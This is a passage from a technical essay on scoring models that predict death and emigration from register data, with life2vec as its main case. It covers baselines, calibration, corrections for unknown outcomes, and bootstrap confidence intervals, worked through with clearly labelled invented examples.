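4. Compare its AUC with that of an official life table on the same people. If the regression does clearly worse, something is wrong with the fit.

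Tuning can matter more than the difference between two kinds of model. The supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* lists 24 settings that the team tried for the recurrent network. After five rounds of training, the AUL on the validation data ranged from 0.738 to 0.791. That spread is almost five times the final difference of 0.011 between life2vec and the recurrent network, so a careless choice of settings could have made the recurrent network look much worse than it is.

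### Do complex models beat good simple ones?

*The limits of predicting individual-level longevity* (Badolato, Decter-Frain and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 statistical and machine-learning models of lifespan, using more than 150 predictors from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. The two kinds of model were about equally accurate, and the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's announcement of the results, *Individual-Level Mortality Predictions* (2026), reports that machine learning brought no significant improvement over classical methods.

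The simplest predictor in that study was a Kaplan-Meier curve, which shows the share of the whole sample still alive at each time. It gives everyone the same prediction, so its AUC is 0.5, like the majority-class baseline's. The classical models with the full set of predictors were much harder to beat.

The result looks different from life2vec's, where the neural networks performed much better than logistic regression. One likely reason is that the survey's predictors include ready-made summaries of health, habits and finances, which a simple model can use directly. Life2vec's logistic regression had only counts of individual register entries, so it could not use their order or combinations.

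In a conference abstract, Badolato and colleagues reported a best average AUC of 0.87 for people over 50, but their models failed to account for most of the differences in lifespan between individuals. A model can get a high AUC by ranking 85-year-olds above 55-year-olds, even if it can't predict which of the 85-year-olds will die first. By the formula above, age alone would give an AUC of 0.77 across a 40-year age range.

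The clearest test of an age-and-sex baseline comes from a study of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. In *A Closer Look at Mortality Risk Prediction from Electrocardiograms*, Lukyanenko, Mayourian and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 models to predict death from any cause. Their main score was concordance, which is similar to AUC but used for data with times of death. Each time someone dies, that person's predicted risk is compared with the risks of the people still under observation. Concordance is the share of these comparisons in which the person who died had the higher predicted risk. The table shows the median results.

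| Test data | Age and sex | ECG alone | ECG, age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care in Brazil | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Hospital in Boston | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Children's hospital in Boston | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

In Brazil, a neural network with millions of weights barely beat a baseline of age and sex. Without that baseline, its score of 0.80 would look better than the 0.77 from the Boston hospital, where the ECG added far more. The patients' state of health is a better explanation for this contrast than the range of ages, which was similar in the two adult datasets (the standard deviation was 19.8 years in Brazil and 17.1 in Boston). About 15% of the Boston ECGs preceded a death within a year, compared with 1.2% in Brazil, and age matters less than the illness among seriously ill patients. Lukyanenko and colleagues also suggest that ECG models may add more in acute care.

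The size of the gain also depends on the score. For predictions of death within a year in Brazil, adding the ECG to age and sex raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.04 to 0.07, but raised concordance only from 0.79 to 0.82. The ECG seems to have helped most at the top of the ranking, which affects the precision-recall area more than concordance.

The simple baseline also performed better on data from another country. An age-and-sex model trained in the Boston hospital scored 0.79 in Brazil, as high as one trained in Brazil. The ECG model from Boston scored only 0.62 in Brazil, and 0.70 with age and sex included. Lukyanenko and colleagues also reviewed 14 earlier studies that each trained models on more than 25,000 ECGs, and found that fewer than half explicitly compared their models with simpler baselines.

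### Calibration and the Brier score

Predicted risks are well calibrated if they match how often the event happens. Among people with a predicted risk of 5%, about 5% should die. To check this, we sort people into groups by predicted risk and compare the average prediction in each group with the share who died.

An official life table is usually well calibrated for the population it describes, as long as death rates have not changed much. It may be less well calibrated for a selected group, such as people with 12 registered incomes in a year, who may be healthier or sicker than average for their age. It would also predict too few deaths in a test sample that over-represents people who died.

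Calibration matters to anyone who needs to know the size of a risk, not just its rank. An insurer setting a premium, for example, must know whether a customer's risk is 1% or 20%. Accuracy and MCC depend only on which cases are flagged, and AUL depends only on how cases are ranked, so none of them measures whether a life table's probabilities are realistic.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a death and 0 for a survival. A person with a predicted risk of 0.07 contributes (1 − 0.07)² = 0.865 if they die and 0.07² = 0.005 if they survive. Lower scores are better, and a perfect prediction scores 0.

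In an invented group of 1,000 people, 5 of the 500 younger ones and 35 of the 500 older ones die. The table compares four ways of predicting the deaths.

| Prediction | Risk for younger people | Risk for older people | Brier score | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies | 0% | 0% | 0.0400 | 0.50 |
| Average risk for everyone | 4% | 4% | 0.0384 | 0.50 |
| Life table | 1% | 7% | 0.0375 | 0.70 |
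| Life table's odds × 24, as after balanced training | 20% | 64% | 0.219 | 0.70 |

The last two predictions have the same accuracy, MCC and AUL when the cut-off is set at average risk. But the Brier score after balanced training is almost six times as high, and much worse than the score for predicting that nobody dies. Converting the scores back to real risks, as described earlier for life2vec, would remove the difference.

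Brier scores for rare events are hard to interpret on their own because even a useless prediction can score near 0. Predicting the prevalence π for everyone scores π(1 − π), which is 0.0384 here. The life table scores 0.0375, so its Brier skill score is 1 − 0.0375 / 0.0384, or 2.3%. Even a table with exactly the right risk for each age group can have a skill score this low, because most individual deaths remain unpredictable.

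A model can also be well calibrated over one period and not over another. The models for centenarians in Hong Kong were poorly calibrated for death within five years, which AUC does not measure. Badolato and colleagues reported a Brier score averaged over the follow-up period alongside AUC. *Stop Chasing the C-index* (2025), a position paper on models of survival time, argues against judging such models by ranking alone, as the C-index (also called concordance) does. It recommends deciding what the predictions are for, then choosing a score that suits that purpose.

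Researchers evaluating a mortality model should at least convert its scores to probabilities of death and report their Brier score next to that of an official life table. Both Brier scores should come from a sample with the normal prevalence of death. Life2vec's supplement has no Brier scores or calibration results, so readers can't tell how well its converted scores would work as probabilities.

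### A similar baseline for emigration

The life2vec team reported no age-and-sex baseline for emigration. The equivalent of a life table would be a table of emigration rates by age, sex and country of birth. Country of birth belongs in it because immigrants are often more likely to leave a country than people born there.

To build the table, we would group everyone living in Denmark on an earlier date by age band, sex and country of birth. The predicted risk for each person in the test is the share of the matching group that emigrated within a period as long as the test period. We would need to merge small groups, for example by region of birth, because a rate based on 20 people is mostly chance. A table also handles age better than a single weight would, because emigration, unlike death, does not rise steadily with age.

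Even a cruder rule might be hard to beat. Suppose 10% of the people were born abroad and 12% of them emigrate, compared with 1.7% of those born in Denmark. These rates are invented, but they give an overall prevalence of 2.7%, matching the figure reconstructed for life2vec's test. Flagging everyone born abroad would find 44% of the emigrants, with a false positive rate of 9% and an MCC of 0.19.

Life2vec's published C-MCC for emigration is 0.168. The invented rule scores higher partly because it flags 10% of people, while life2vec flagged about 28%. The rule's balanced accuracy would be lower, at 0.67 against life2vec's 0.731. The real Danish rates may be less favorable to such a rule, but life2vec's data included whether each person was of Danish or foreign origin, so the team could have tested this baseline with one variable it already had.

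## People whose outcome is unknown

A national register usually stops following people when they leave the country. If a Danish resident moves to Spain in 2017 and dies there in 2018, the Danish registers may never record the death. Statisticians call such an outcome censored, because the record ends before the outcome is known. Counting these people as survivors makes most scores slightly too low. Correcting this requires a number that the life2vec team does not give with its results.

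Someone who dies in 2017 cannot emigrate in 2018, so we know that they did not emigrate that year, but not whether they would have if they had lived. Some emigrations also go unrecorded because people leave without telling the authorities.

### Counting the lost as survivors

Suppose we use a register to follow 100,000 people for four years and lose track of 2,700 of them. In that time 7,465 people die, including 465 of the lost, whose deaths go unrecorded. A model flags 70% of the people who die, whether or not the death is recorded, and 12% of the survivors. The table shows the model's scores if we knew every outcome and if we counted everyone without a recorded death as a survivor. We also assume an AUC of 0.87.

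| Score | Every outcome known | Lost counted as survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| False positive rate | 12.0% | 12.3% |
| Precision | 32.0% | 30.0% |
| Plain accuracy | 86.7% | 86.5% |
| Majority-class accuracy | 92.5% | 93.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.790 | 0.789 |
| F1 | 0.439 | 0.420 |
| MCC | 0.412 | 0.398 |
| AUC | 0.870 | 0.868 |
| AUL | 0.842 | 0.842 |

The model correctly flags about 326 of the 465 unseen deaths, but these count as false alarms, which lowers precision, F1 and MCC. Accuracy also falls, because the model loses credit for those 326 correct predictions and wrongly gains credit for only the 139 unseen deaths it missed. If its recall were below 50%, accuracy would rise instead. The majority-class baseline wrongly gains credit for all 465, so the model's accuracy falls further behind the baseline's.

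### Positives and the unlabelled

*Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, the life2vec paper, uses positive-unlabelled learning. People known to have died are the positives, and everyone else is unlabelled, including survivors and the "handful" of people whose outcomes are unknown.

The approach suits problems in which nobody can confirm a negative. Jiang and colleagues give the example of credit card fraud, where a bank learns of some frauds from complaints but can't be sure that the other accounts are clean. A register, by contrast, shows that most people were still alive at the end of the period, and pooling them with the unlabelled discards this information. The charts in the supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* keep the two groups separate.

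During training, the team also added a constant to the model's survival score for each unlabelled person before calculating the error. This reduced the penalty for predicting a high risk for someone not known to have died. They chose the constant that gave the best AUL. If the constant was above zero, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a somewhat below-average risk, whereas with ordinary balanced training it would correspond to the average risk.

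### Correcting the scores

For its corrected scores, the life2vec article cites Ramola, Jain and Radivojac (2019), in *Estimating classification accuracy in positive-unlabeled learning*. Their correction uses three shares:

- c is the share of all tested people who are labelled positive, such as those with a recorded death.
- α is the share of positives among the unlabelled.
- β is the share of true positives among the labelled. It is 1 if every recorded death is real.

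The true prevalence is then π = cβ + (1 − c)α. In the invented test, c is 0.07, α is 465 / 93,000 = 0.005 and β is 1, so π is 0.07465.

The correction for MCC follows in four steps:

1. The measured recall is an average over the labelled people, a share β of whom are positives. It equals β × recall + (1 − β) × false positive rate.
2. In the same way, the measured false positive rate is α × recall + (1 − α) × false positive rate. Subtracting this from the measured recall gives (β − α) times the true gap between recall and false positive rate.
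3. The flagged share θ doesn't depend on the labels, so it is already correct.
4. MCC is the gap times √(π(1 − π) / (θ(1 − θ))), but the measured version, MCC_pu, has c in place of π. Correcting both the gap and the prevalence gives

MCC = MCC_pu × √(π(1 − π) / (c(1 − c))) / (β − α)

Balanced accuracy needs only the correction to the gap:

balanced accuracy = 1/2 + (measured balanced accuracy − 1/2) / (β − α)

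In the invented test, the square root is √(0.0691 / 0.0651) = 1.030, and dividing by 0.995 gives 1.035. The correction raises MCC by about 3.5%, from 0.398 to 0.412. When β is 1 and α is small, the relative increase is roughly α / (2c), so the same α matters more when the event is rarer. Balanced accuracy rises only from 0.789 to 0.790.

The right value of α depends on how the data were collected. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) distinguishes two cases. In the first, the unlabelled people are those who remain after the labelled positives are removed, so α is lower than the prevalence. In the second, they are a separate sample of the whole population, so α equals the prevalence. A register study is an example of the first case. Treating the invented test as the second case, with α set to 0.07, would raise MCC by 44% instead of 3.5%.

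Ramola and colleagues tested the correction on 14 data sets, mostly biomedical, with every label known. They hid most of the labels, leaving one labelled case for every ten unlabelled ones, and made as many as 30% of the positive labels wrong. For each setting, they drew 50 random samples and trained an ensemble of 100 small neural networks on each sample. At each measure's best cut-off, the uncorrected MCC, F1 and balanced accuracy were much too low. Uncorrected accuracy was too high, as one would expect when a classifier that flags nobody already scores 10/11, or 91%.

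The correction recovered the true scores almost perfectly when it used the true α and β, but its scores were slightly too high when the AlphaMax algorithm estimated α and β from the data. Ramola and colleagues chose the labelled positives at random, so their tests do not show how well the correction works when some positives are more likely to be labelled than others.

### Which comparisons stay the same

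The factor that corrects MCC depends only on c, α and β, so it is the same for every model and every cut-off. Correcting MCC therefore doesn't change how models rank, and the same is true of balanced accuracy. Ramola and colleagues also prove that, for a model that is better than random, the uncorrected value of either measure is never higher than the true value.

The corrections for accuracy and F1 depend on the model. When β is 1, accuracy changes by (π − c) × (2 × recall − 1), so models with different recalls get different corrections. The correction for F1 depends on how many people the model flags.

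In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 people die, but the register records only 50 of the deaths. A broad model flags 120 people, 80 of whom die. A strict model flags 50 people, 48 of whom die. Each model flags the same share of the people whose deaths were recorded as of those whose deaths were not.

| Score | Broad model, true | Broad model, measured | Strict model, true | Strict model, measured |
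|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 91.0% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| MCC | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.45 |

The strict model has the higher measured F1, although the broad model's true F1 is much higher. Flagging nobody has a true accuracy of 90%, the lowest of the three, but a measured accuracy of 95%, the highest.

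Incomplete labels can also lead to a poor choice of cut-off. Ramola and colleagues worked through a case with two normal curves, a prevalence of 30% and only 10% of cases labelled. The cut-off with the highest MCC was the same with true and incomplete labels, although the MCC fell from 0.66 with true labels to 0.22 with incomplete ones. The incomplete labels changed the best cut-off for F1, and made the best cut-off for accuracy so high that the model flagged almost nobody.

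### Why AUL needs no correction

AUL compares the positives with the whole tested population, which doesn't depend on the labels. If the recorded deaths are a random sample of all deaths, they will rank about as high as the others. So AUL calculated from the recorded deaths alone approaches the true AUL as the test grows, without needing α. AUC needs a correction because some of the negatives it uses are unrecorded deaths.

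Jiang and colleagues prove this for recall at each flagged share, and therefore for the area under the lift curve. Their upper bound on the probability of a given error shrinks exponentially with the number of people, but it is loose. For 100,000 people with 7,000 recorded deaths, the bound on the probability that recall at a given flagged share is off by more than 0.1 is still at least 8%. The actual error would usually be far smaller.

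The proof assumes that every positive has the same chance of being labelled. The correction for MCC similarly assumes that labelled and unlabelled positives have the same characteristics.

### Are deaths missed at random?

For emigrants, the assumption is almost certainly false, because people who move abroad tend to be younger and healthier than those who stay. Life2vec's results also contradict the assumption. Its AUL for predicting emigration was 0.802, but would have been about 0.5 if emigration were unrelated to what is in the records. Since the register misses deaths that happen after emigration, some people's deaths must be much more likely to go unrecorded than others'.

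Late deaths are more likely to go unseen than early ones, because a person who would die in the fourth year has had more time to emigrate beforehand than one who would die in the first year. They are also harder to predict. According to the supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, recall fell as the time between the prediction and the death grew.

Both effects probably make the unseen deaths harder to predict than the recorded ones, so the measured recall and AUL would be too high. People who go abroad for treatment or return to their country of birth when seriously ill might have the opposite effect, because their deaths would be easy to predict from hospital records.

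The error in AUL is easy to calculate because the true value is an average over recorded and unseen deaths. Suppose the average rank of the recorded deaths gives an AUL of 0.845 and that of the unseen deaths gives 0.70. The true AUL is then 0.836 if 6.2% of deaths are unseen, as in the first invented test, and 0.843 if 1.4% are.

Larger losses can change which model looks better. Wang, Wen and Morrison (2024), in *Imperfect gold standard gene sets yield inaccurate evaluation*, simulated genes that could cause a disease through either of two mechanisms and compared two classifiers, each based on one mechanism. When the labels over-represented genes that acted through the weaker predictor, the worse classifier had the higher AUC. When they over-represented genes that acted through the stronger predictor, both AUCs were wrong but the classifiers were still ranked correctly.

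Wang and colleagues report that 13.5% of the positives were mislabelled in the case where the order changed. By a rough calculation, the labelling formula they print would leave two thirds of the positives unlabelled. Either share is probably far larger than the share of deaths that life2vec missed.

### What α did life2vec use?

Ramola and colleagues recommend publishing the uncorrected and corrected scores together with the estimated α and β. Life2vec's methods section and results tables give only the corrected scores. The corrected MCC requires an estimate of α, although the training method did not.

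A realistic α would be very small. The share of emigrants reconstructed earlier for the emigration test was 2.7%. If the mortality test lost the same share, it would lose 2,700 people out of 100,000. If they died at the same rate as everyone else and left halfway through the period on average, there would be about 100 unrecorded deaths among them. α would then be about 0.001, and the correction would raise MCC by less than 1%.

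The formulas also show that Ramola and colleagues' corrected recall, false positive rate, prevalence and flagged share are consistent with a single confusion table, so the relations used to rebuild the tables still hold after the correction. But the rebuilt prevalence of 7.6% is then the corrected one, which includes the estimated unseen deaths.

The team's α may therefore have been much too large. If 5% of the tested people had recorded deaths, α would have to be 2.7% to bring the prevalence to 7.6% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.027 = 0.076). That is about the share of people who emigrated, so the calculation may have counted everyone with an unknown outcome as dead. In that case, the correction would have raised MCC by 25%, from an uncorrected 0.33 to the published 0.413. This is a conjecture, and a test sample with extra deaths would explain the prevalence equally well. Knowing the value of α would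 make it possible to tell which explanation is right.

### Dropping the lost or reweighting the rest

The simplest alternative to the positive-unlabelled approach is to leave out everyone whose outcome is unknown. In the test of 100,000 people, leaving out the 2,700 lost to follow-up gives an MCC of 0.407, while counting them as survivors gives 0.398. The true value is 0.412. However, leaving them out means the scores describe only people who could be followed in the register. If many of those lost are young and healthy, this removes survivors who are easy to predict and can make the model look worse.

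A more careful method gives extra weight to people who resemble the lost but stayed:

1. Use the records to estimate each person's chance of remaining under observation.
2. Give each person with a known outcome a weight of one divided by that chance.
3. Calculate the confusion table, or the lift curve, from the weights instead of from the number of people.

Suppose 100 younger and 400 older people die. The register records 80 of the younger deaths and 380 of the older ones. The model correctly predicts 50% of the younger deaths and 75% of the older ones, so its recall on the recorded deaths is (40 + 285) / 460 = 70.7%. Weighting the recorded younger deaths by 1 / 0.8 and the older ones by 1 / 0.95 gives the true recall, (50 + 300) / 500 = 70%.

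Each person's weight must depend on how long they had to stay in Denmark for their outcome to be known. This is one year for someone who dies after one year and four years for a survivor. If 0.7% of people leave each year, the weights are 1 / 0.993 = 1.007 for the person who died and 1 / 0.993⁴ = 1.028 for the survivor.

Wang and colleagues consider such weights impossible for genes, because nobody knows what all the true positives look like. Weighting is more feasible in a register study, which has records on everyone, including which people left. It still fails if people who leave have a different risk of dying than people with similar records who stay.

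Other researchers have built models for labels that are not missing at random. *Augmented prediction of a true class for Positive Unlabeled data* (Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk, 2024) lets the chance of being labelled depend on a case's characteristics. Wang, Chen and colleagues estimate that chance and use it to weight the labelled positives in training. *Predicting Partially Observed Long-Term Outcomes with Adversarial Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation* (Yan, 2025) tests a method on images and hospital records. In most cases, the method did nearly as well as a model trained on complete outcomes. These methods are mainly for improving predictions, and a study would still need a sound way to score them.

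### Competing risks

Competing-risk methods predict which event happens first. In a register study, the possible outcomes within four years would be death in Denmark, emigration, or neither, so an emigrant would have a known outcome.

For mortality, this changes the question from whether a person will die to whether they will die before leaving Denmark. Suppose 0.4% of a group die each year. With no emigration, 1.59% die within four years. If 0.7% also emigrate each year, 1.57% die in Denmark first. If 20% emigrate each year, only 1.17% do, although their risk of dying is the same. A health service planning for deaths in Denmark might want this lower figure, but an insurer whose policies also cover customers abroad would not.

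Death prevents later emigration, so the competing-risk question is the natural one here, and a person who dies without having left is a true negative. Treating that person as unlabelled, with a chance of being a hidden emigrant, would make sense only if the question were who would have emigrated in a world without deaths.

### Best and worst cases

Bounds on the scores avoid assumptions about who was lost to follow-up. We find them by filling in the unknown outcomes in the ways that give the best and worst possible scores. In the test of 100,000 people, the model flags about 600 of the 2,700 lost. Its scores are best if those 600 died and the other 2,100 survived, and worst if the 600 survived and the 2,100 died.

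| Outcomes of the 2,700 lost | Recall | Precision | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All survived | 70.0% | 30.0% | 0.40 |
| Best case | 72.4% | 33.7% | 0.43 |
| Worst case | 53.8% | 30.0% | 0.32 |
| Best case with at most 500 deaths | 72.0% | 33.1% | 0.43 |
| Worst case with at most 500 deaths | 65.3% | 30.0% | 0.38 |

The worst case is very unlikely, since it requires 78% of the people with unknown outcomes to have died, all of them people with low predicted risk. The bounds are more useful with a limit on the number of deaths. A limit of 500 allows a death rate in this group about two and a half times that of everyone else, and recall then stays between 65% and 72%. Precision has narrow bounds even without a limit, because only the 600 flagged people can change it.

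Even with the limit, MCC can range from 0.38 to 0.43. This range is about four times as wide as life2vec's published confidence interval of 0.410 to 0.422, which reflects only the chance variation from resampling the people in the test set.

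## Building a bootstrap confidence interval

A confidence interval shows how much a score might have differed if the test set had happened to contain other people. When the event is rare, the interval's width depends mostly on the number of positives, so a test on 100,000 people can still give a wide interval if only a few dozen of them die. The bootstrap estimates this variation by drawing many new test sets from the original.

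### The procedure

1. Fix the model and its cut-off. Nobody retrains or retunes anything from here on.
2. From the n people in the test set, draw n at random with replacement. Some people appear twice or more, and about 37% do not appear at all.
3. Recompute the score on the people drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits. With 5,000 repetitions, this leaves out the lowest 125 and the highest 125.

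In the invented example of 1,000 people, the model finds 24 of 40 deaths with 96 false alarms, and its MCC is 0.30. One bootstrap draw might contain 37 deaths, 20 of them flagged, and 99 false alarms among 963 survivors, which gives an MCC of 0.26. Over thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the MCC values would run from about 0.20 to 0.40.

If we drew many test sets from the same population and built a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the score that the model would get on the whole population. The coverage is the share that actually contain it. The score from a second test of the same size would fall inside the first interval only about 83% of the time, because both scores vary by chance.

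The interval also covers only the uncertainty that comes from sampling the test set. Resampling a test set with too many deaths produces new sets with too many deaths. The procedure treats the model as fixed, so the interval does not show how much the score would change if the team retrained the model from another random start. The procedure also assumes that the model was not trained on the people in the test set. Researchers who score a model on its own training data must first subtract the resulting optimism, and *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* (2026) compares several bootstraps designed for that harder problem.

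### Whole persons or households

Each bootstrap draw should pick independent units. If the data include yearly predictions for the same person, the bootstrap should resample people and keep all of each person's records together. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, a paper on a diagnostic test for pigs, simulated repeated measurements on the same animals. When the animals differed greatly, intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true AUC only 63% to 82% of the time.

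If each group has B members and the correlation within groups is ρ, the variance is larger than if the members were independent by a factor of about 1 + ρ(B − 1), a standard formula from survey statistics. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated people who each wrote about 30 texts, with a correlation of about 0.1 within each person's texts. The factor is then about 3.9, so a correct interval is about twice as wide as one that treats the texts as independent. The narrower intervals covered the true value only about 65% of the time in the simulations.

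Families often emigrate together, so a study that tests a model on everyone in a country should resample whole households. This was less necessary for life2vec's test if its subsample of 100,000 was random. The subsample would then have held about 4% of the 2.3 million people in the mortality task, and few of them would have had a partner who was also in it.

### How wide life2vec's intervals should be

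The supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* describes a stratified bootstrap with 5,000 sets of 100,000 people. "Stratified" presumably means that the team drew positives and negatives separately, so that every set had the same number of positives.

We can estimate what such a bootstrap should give for balanced accuracy without running it, using the rebuilt recall (0.696), false positive rate (0.120) and number of deaths (7,600).

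1. The standard error of a proportion p among m people is √(p(1 − p) / m). For recall, this is √(0.696 × 0.304 / 7,600) = 0.0053.
2. For the false positive rate, it is √(0.120 × 0.880 / 92,400) = 0.0011.
3. Balanced accuracy is half of (recall + 1 − false positive rate), so its standard error is half of √(0.0053² + 0.0011²), or 0.0027.
4. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which is ±0.005.

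The published interval, from 0.782 to 0.794, is ±0.006. About 96% of the variance in this calculation comes from the people who died, although they are only 7.6% of the sample. With 76 deaths among 1,000 people, the interval would be ten times as wide, from about 0.74 to 0.84.

For the same reason, adding survivors barely narrows the interval. The team scored 100,000 of the roughly 345,000 people available. Scoring everyone would have narrowed the interval by almost half if the 100,000 were a random subsample, but would have hardly changed it if they already included most of the deaths in the test set.

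### Plain or stratified draws

A plain bootstrap resamples positives and negatives together, so the number of positives varies from one resample to the next. This variation widens the intervals for MCC and F1 but doesn't affect balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on prevalence. The table shows the interval widths calculated from the rebuilt mortality table, using the same kind of approximation.

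| Score | Stratified | Plain | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | ±0.0053 | ±0.0053 | ±0.006 |
| MCC | ±0.0075 | ±0.0081 | ±0.006 |
| F1 | ±0.0062 | ±0.0078 | ±0.008 |

Plain draws make the interval for MCC a little under a tenth wider, and the one for F1 about a quarter wider.

The choice between a plain and a stratified bootstrap depends on how the researchers collected the test set. If they took a random sample of the population, its prevalence is partly due to chance, and a plain bootstrap includes that variation. If they decided in advance how many positives to include, prevalence did not vary by chance, and a stratified bootstrap is correct. The interval then applies to a population with that prevalence. For life2vec, the choice depends on what "semi-random" means. The difference between the two methods is small compared with the effect of the uncertain prevalence itself.

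### What the published widths suggest

The published intervals for balanced accuracy are slightly too wide for 7,600 deaths. This is clearer for the random guess, whose interval should be a little under ±0.006 but is ±0.007 in the supplement. Between 5,500 and 6,000 deaths in each set would fit the published widths better.

The gap is much larger for emigration. The rebuilt table has 2,740 emigrants, which should give life2vec's balanced accuracy an interval of ±0.008. The published interval runs from 0.719 to 0.744, or about ±0.0125, which is the width we would expect from only about 1,300 emigrants.

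There are at least two possible explanations. The sets may have held fewer than 100,000 people, or they may have held fewer recorded positives than the rebuilt tables imply, because the correction for unknown outcomes added an estimate of the unrecorded positives. For mortality, a chart in the supplement supports the second explanation. It shows the number of known deaths in several groups, and its scale ends at 5,000, although one of the groups is everyone born in Denmark.

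If the second explanation also holds for emigration, the correction roughly doubled the number of emigrants, and life2vec's uncorrected MCC on that task would be between 0.11 and 0.12 instead of 0.168. Listing the number of recorded positives in each test in the supplement could show which explanation is correct.

### Oddities in the published table

Life2vec's main score on mortality, a C-MCC of 0.413, is close to the bottom of its interval of 0.410 to 0.422. Although bootstrap intervals can be lopsided, one based on thousands of deaths should be almost symmetrical around the score, as the recurrent network's is. Life2vec's interval is also narrower than those of the other two neural networks, and narrower than the calculated ±0.0075. With 6,000 recorded deaths, the calculation gives limits of 0.404 and 0.422. The upper limit matches the reported one, so the reported lower limit of 0.410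 may be a misprint for 0.404.

The random guess on emigration has a C-MCC of 0.000 with an interval from −0.001 to 0.009. The MCC of a random guess has a standard error of about 1 / √n, so for 100,000 people the interval before any correction should be about ±0.006, symmetric around zero. The lower limit of −0.001 is therefore probably also a misprint, perhaps for −0.009.

The upper limit for life2vec's F1 on mortality is 0.451 in one table and 0.450 in another. Two runs of the same bootstrap with different random draws could easily differ by that much. The supplement has no intervals for AUL.

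### Percentile, basic and bias-corrected intervals

Step 5 of the procedure gives a percentile interval. Two other common types start from the same repetitions.

The basic interval reflects the percentile interval around the original score. If the score is 0.30 and the percentile interval runs from 0.20 to 0.39, the basic interval runs from 0.21 to 0.40.

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval adjusts the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles for bias and skewness. If 54% of the bootstrap scores are below the original score, instead of half, they tend to be slightly too low, and the bias correction moves the percentiles to about the 3.9th and 98.5th. The skewness adjustment requires recomputing the score with each person left out in turn.

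André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, compared the three types. For classification, they used 19 trained models on each of 12 medical imaging tasks. They fitted a smooth distribution to each model's outputs and treated it as the truth. Then they drew 10,000 test sets of each size, mostly between 10 and 250 images, built an interval from every set, and counted how many intervals contained the true score.

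The percentile interval was the most robust of the three. The basic interval was usually the worst, the one exception being average precision averaged over classes, a score that tends to be too high in small samples. BCa had better coverage for AUC and F1 in small samples, but it failed badly for medians, where leaving out one case often doesn't change the result. BCa is the default in SciPy, a widely used Python library, so many researchers use it without choosing it.

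Coverage for accuracy reached about 94% with around 50 test images. Balanced accuracy needed three times as many because it gives a small class as much weight as a large one. Most of the severe failures came from imbalanced data. With 50 test images, imbalanced data accounted for all of the failures for accuracy and 18 of the 23 for balanced accuracy.

No type of interval is dependable for the gain from adding a predictor to a model. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* counted coverage between 94% and 96% as acceptable, and only 18% to 36% of the simulated cases met that standard, depending on the type of interval. Percentile intervals were mostly too wide, and the other types were mostly too narrow.

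With thousands of positives, as in life2vec's test, all these types nearly coincide.

### How many repetitions

With more repetitions, the limits vary less between runs, but the interval does not get narrower, because the sample still contains the same number of people. Each limit of a percentile interval varies between runs by about 8% of a standard error with 1,000 repetitions and about 4% with 5,000. For life2vec's balanced accuracy, 4% of a standard error is 0.0001. André and colleagues used 9,999 repetitions for most of their study and cite a recommendation of 10,000 for routine work. An interval usually took them seconds to compute, so there is little reason to use fewer.

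### When there are few positives

A plain bootstrap sometimes draws a set with no positives, which leaves recall and MCC undefined. If we expect five positives per set, the probability of this is about e^−5, or 0.7%, which is about 34 sets in 5,000. With two expected positives, it is about 14%. MCC is also undefined if the model flags nobody in the set. Software may drop these sets without a warning or count the score as zero, and the two treatments can give different confidence limits. Researchers should report how many such sets there were and how they handled them.

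Every stratified bootstrap sample contains positives, but if there are only five, recall can only be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. Each limit of its confidence interval must also be one of these values.

The percentile interval fails most seriously when the model finds every positive in the test. Every new set then also has a recall of 100%, so the interval shrinks to a single point. If the true recall is 80% and the test has five positives, the model has a 33% chance of finding all five, and the interval then excludes the true recall. Across all possible results, the interval contains the true recall only about two thirds of the time.

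*Machine-Learning-Based Prediction of Preterm Birth in Women with Huge Uterine Fibroids* reports an AUC of 1.00, with a 95% interval from 1.00 to 1.00, for a group of patients with only two positives in the test set. The paper warns against reading this as stable performance. An exact binomial interval for a recall of two out of two would run from 16% to 100%. In another group, the interval ran from 0.47 to 1.00 for AUC but only from 0.85 to 1.00 for accuracy. Accuracy looked more certain because it depended mainly on the many women who gave birth at term.

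Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, warns that the percentile interval "badly under-covers in small samples". In Anglin's simulations with a true recall of 95%, the percentile interval contained the true value 66% of the time with 20 positives and 38% of the time with 10. The reason is again the perfect result, since a model with this recall finds all 10 positives 60% of the time.

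Anglin's remedy is to add one invented person to each cell of the confusion table before drawing. The new sets then include some missed positives even if the model missed none in the test. In simulated test sets of 30 to 500 cases, 10% of them positive, this kept the coverage for F1 at about 95% in almost every condition. The ordinary percentile interval rarely reached 90% coverage in sets of up to 100 cases. Adding two people per cell is riskier because it sometimes overcorrected in tests on single proportions. Anglin did not test the method on MCC or on events rarer than 10%.

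A Bayesian calculation also avoids the problem. Lovell and colleagues start from a prior belief about the recall and the false positive rate, update it with the counts, and compute the resulting distribution of balanced accuracy or MCC exactly, without random draws. If the prior treats every recall as equally likely and the model finds all five positives, there is a 95% probability that the recall is between 54% and 99.6%. With so few positives, the prior affects the result considerably, so researchers need to report which one they used.

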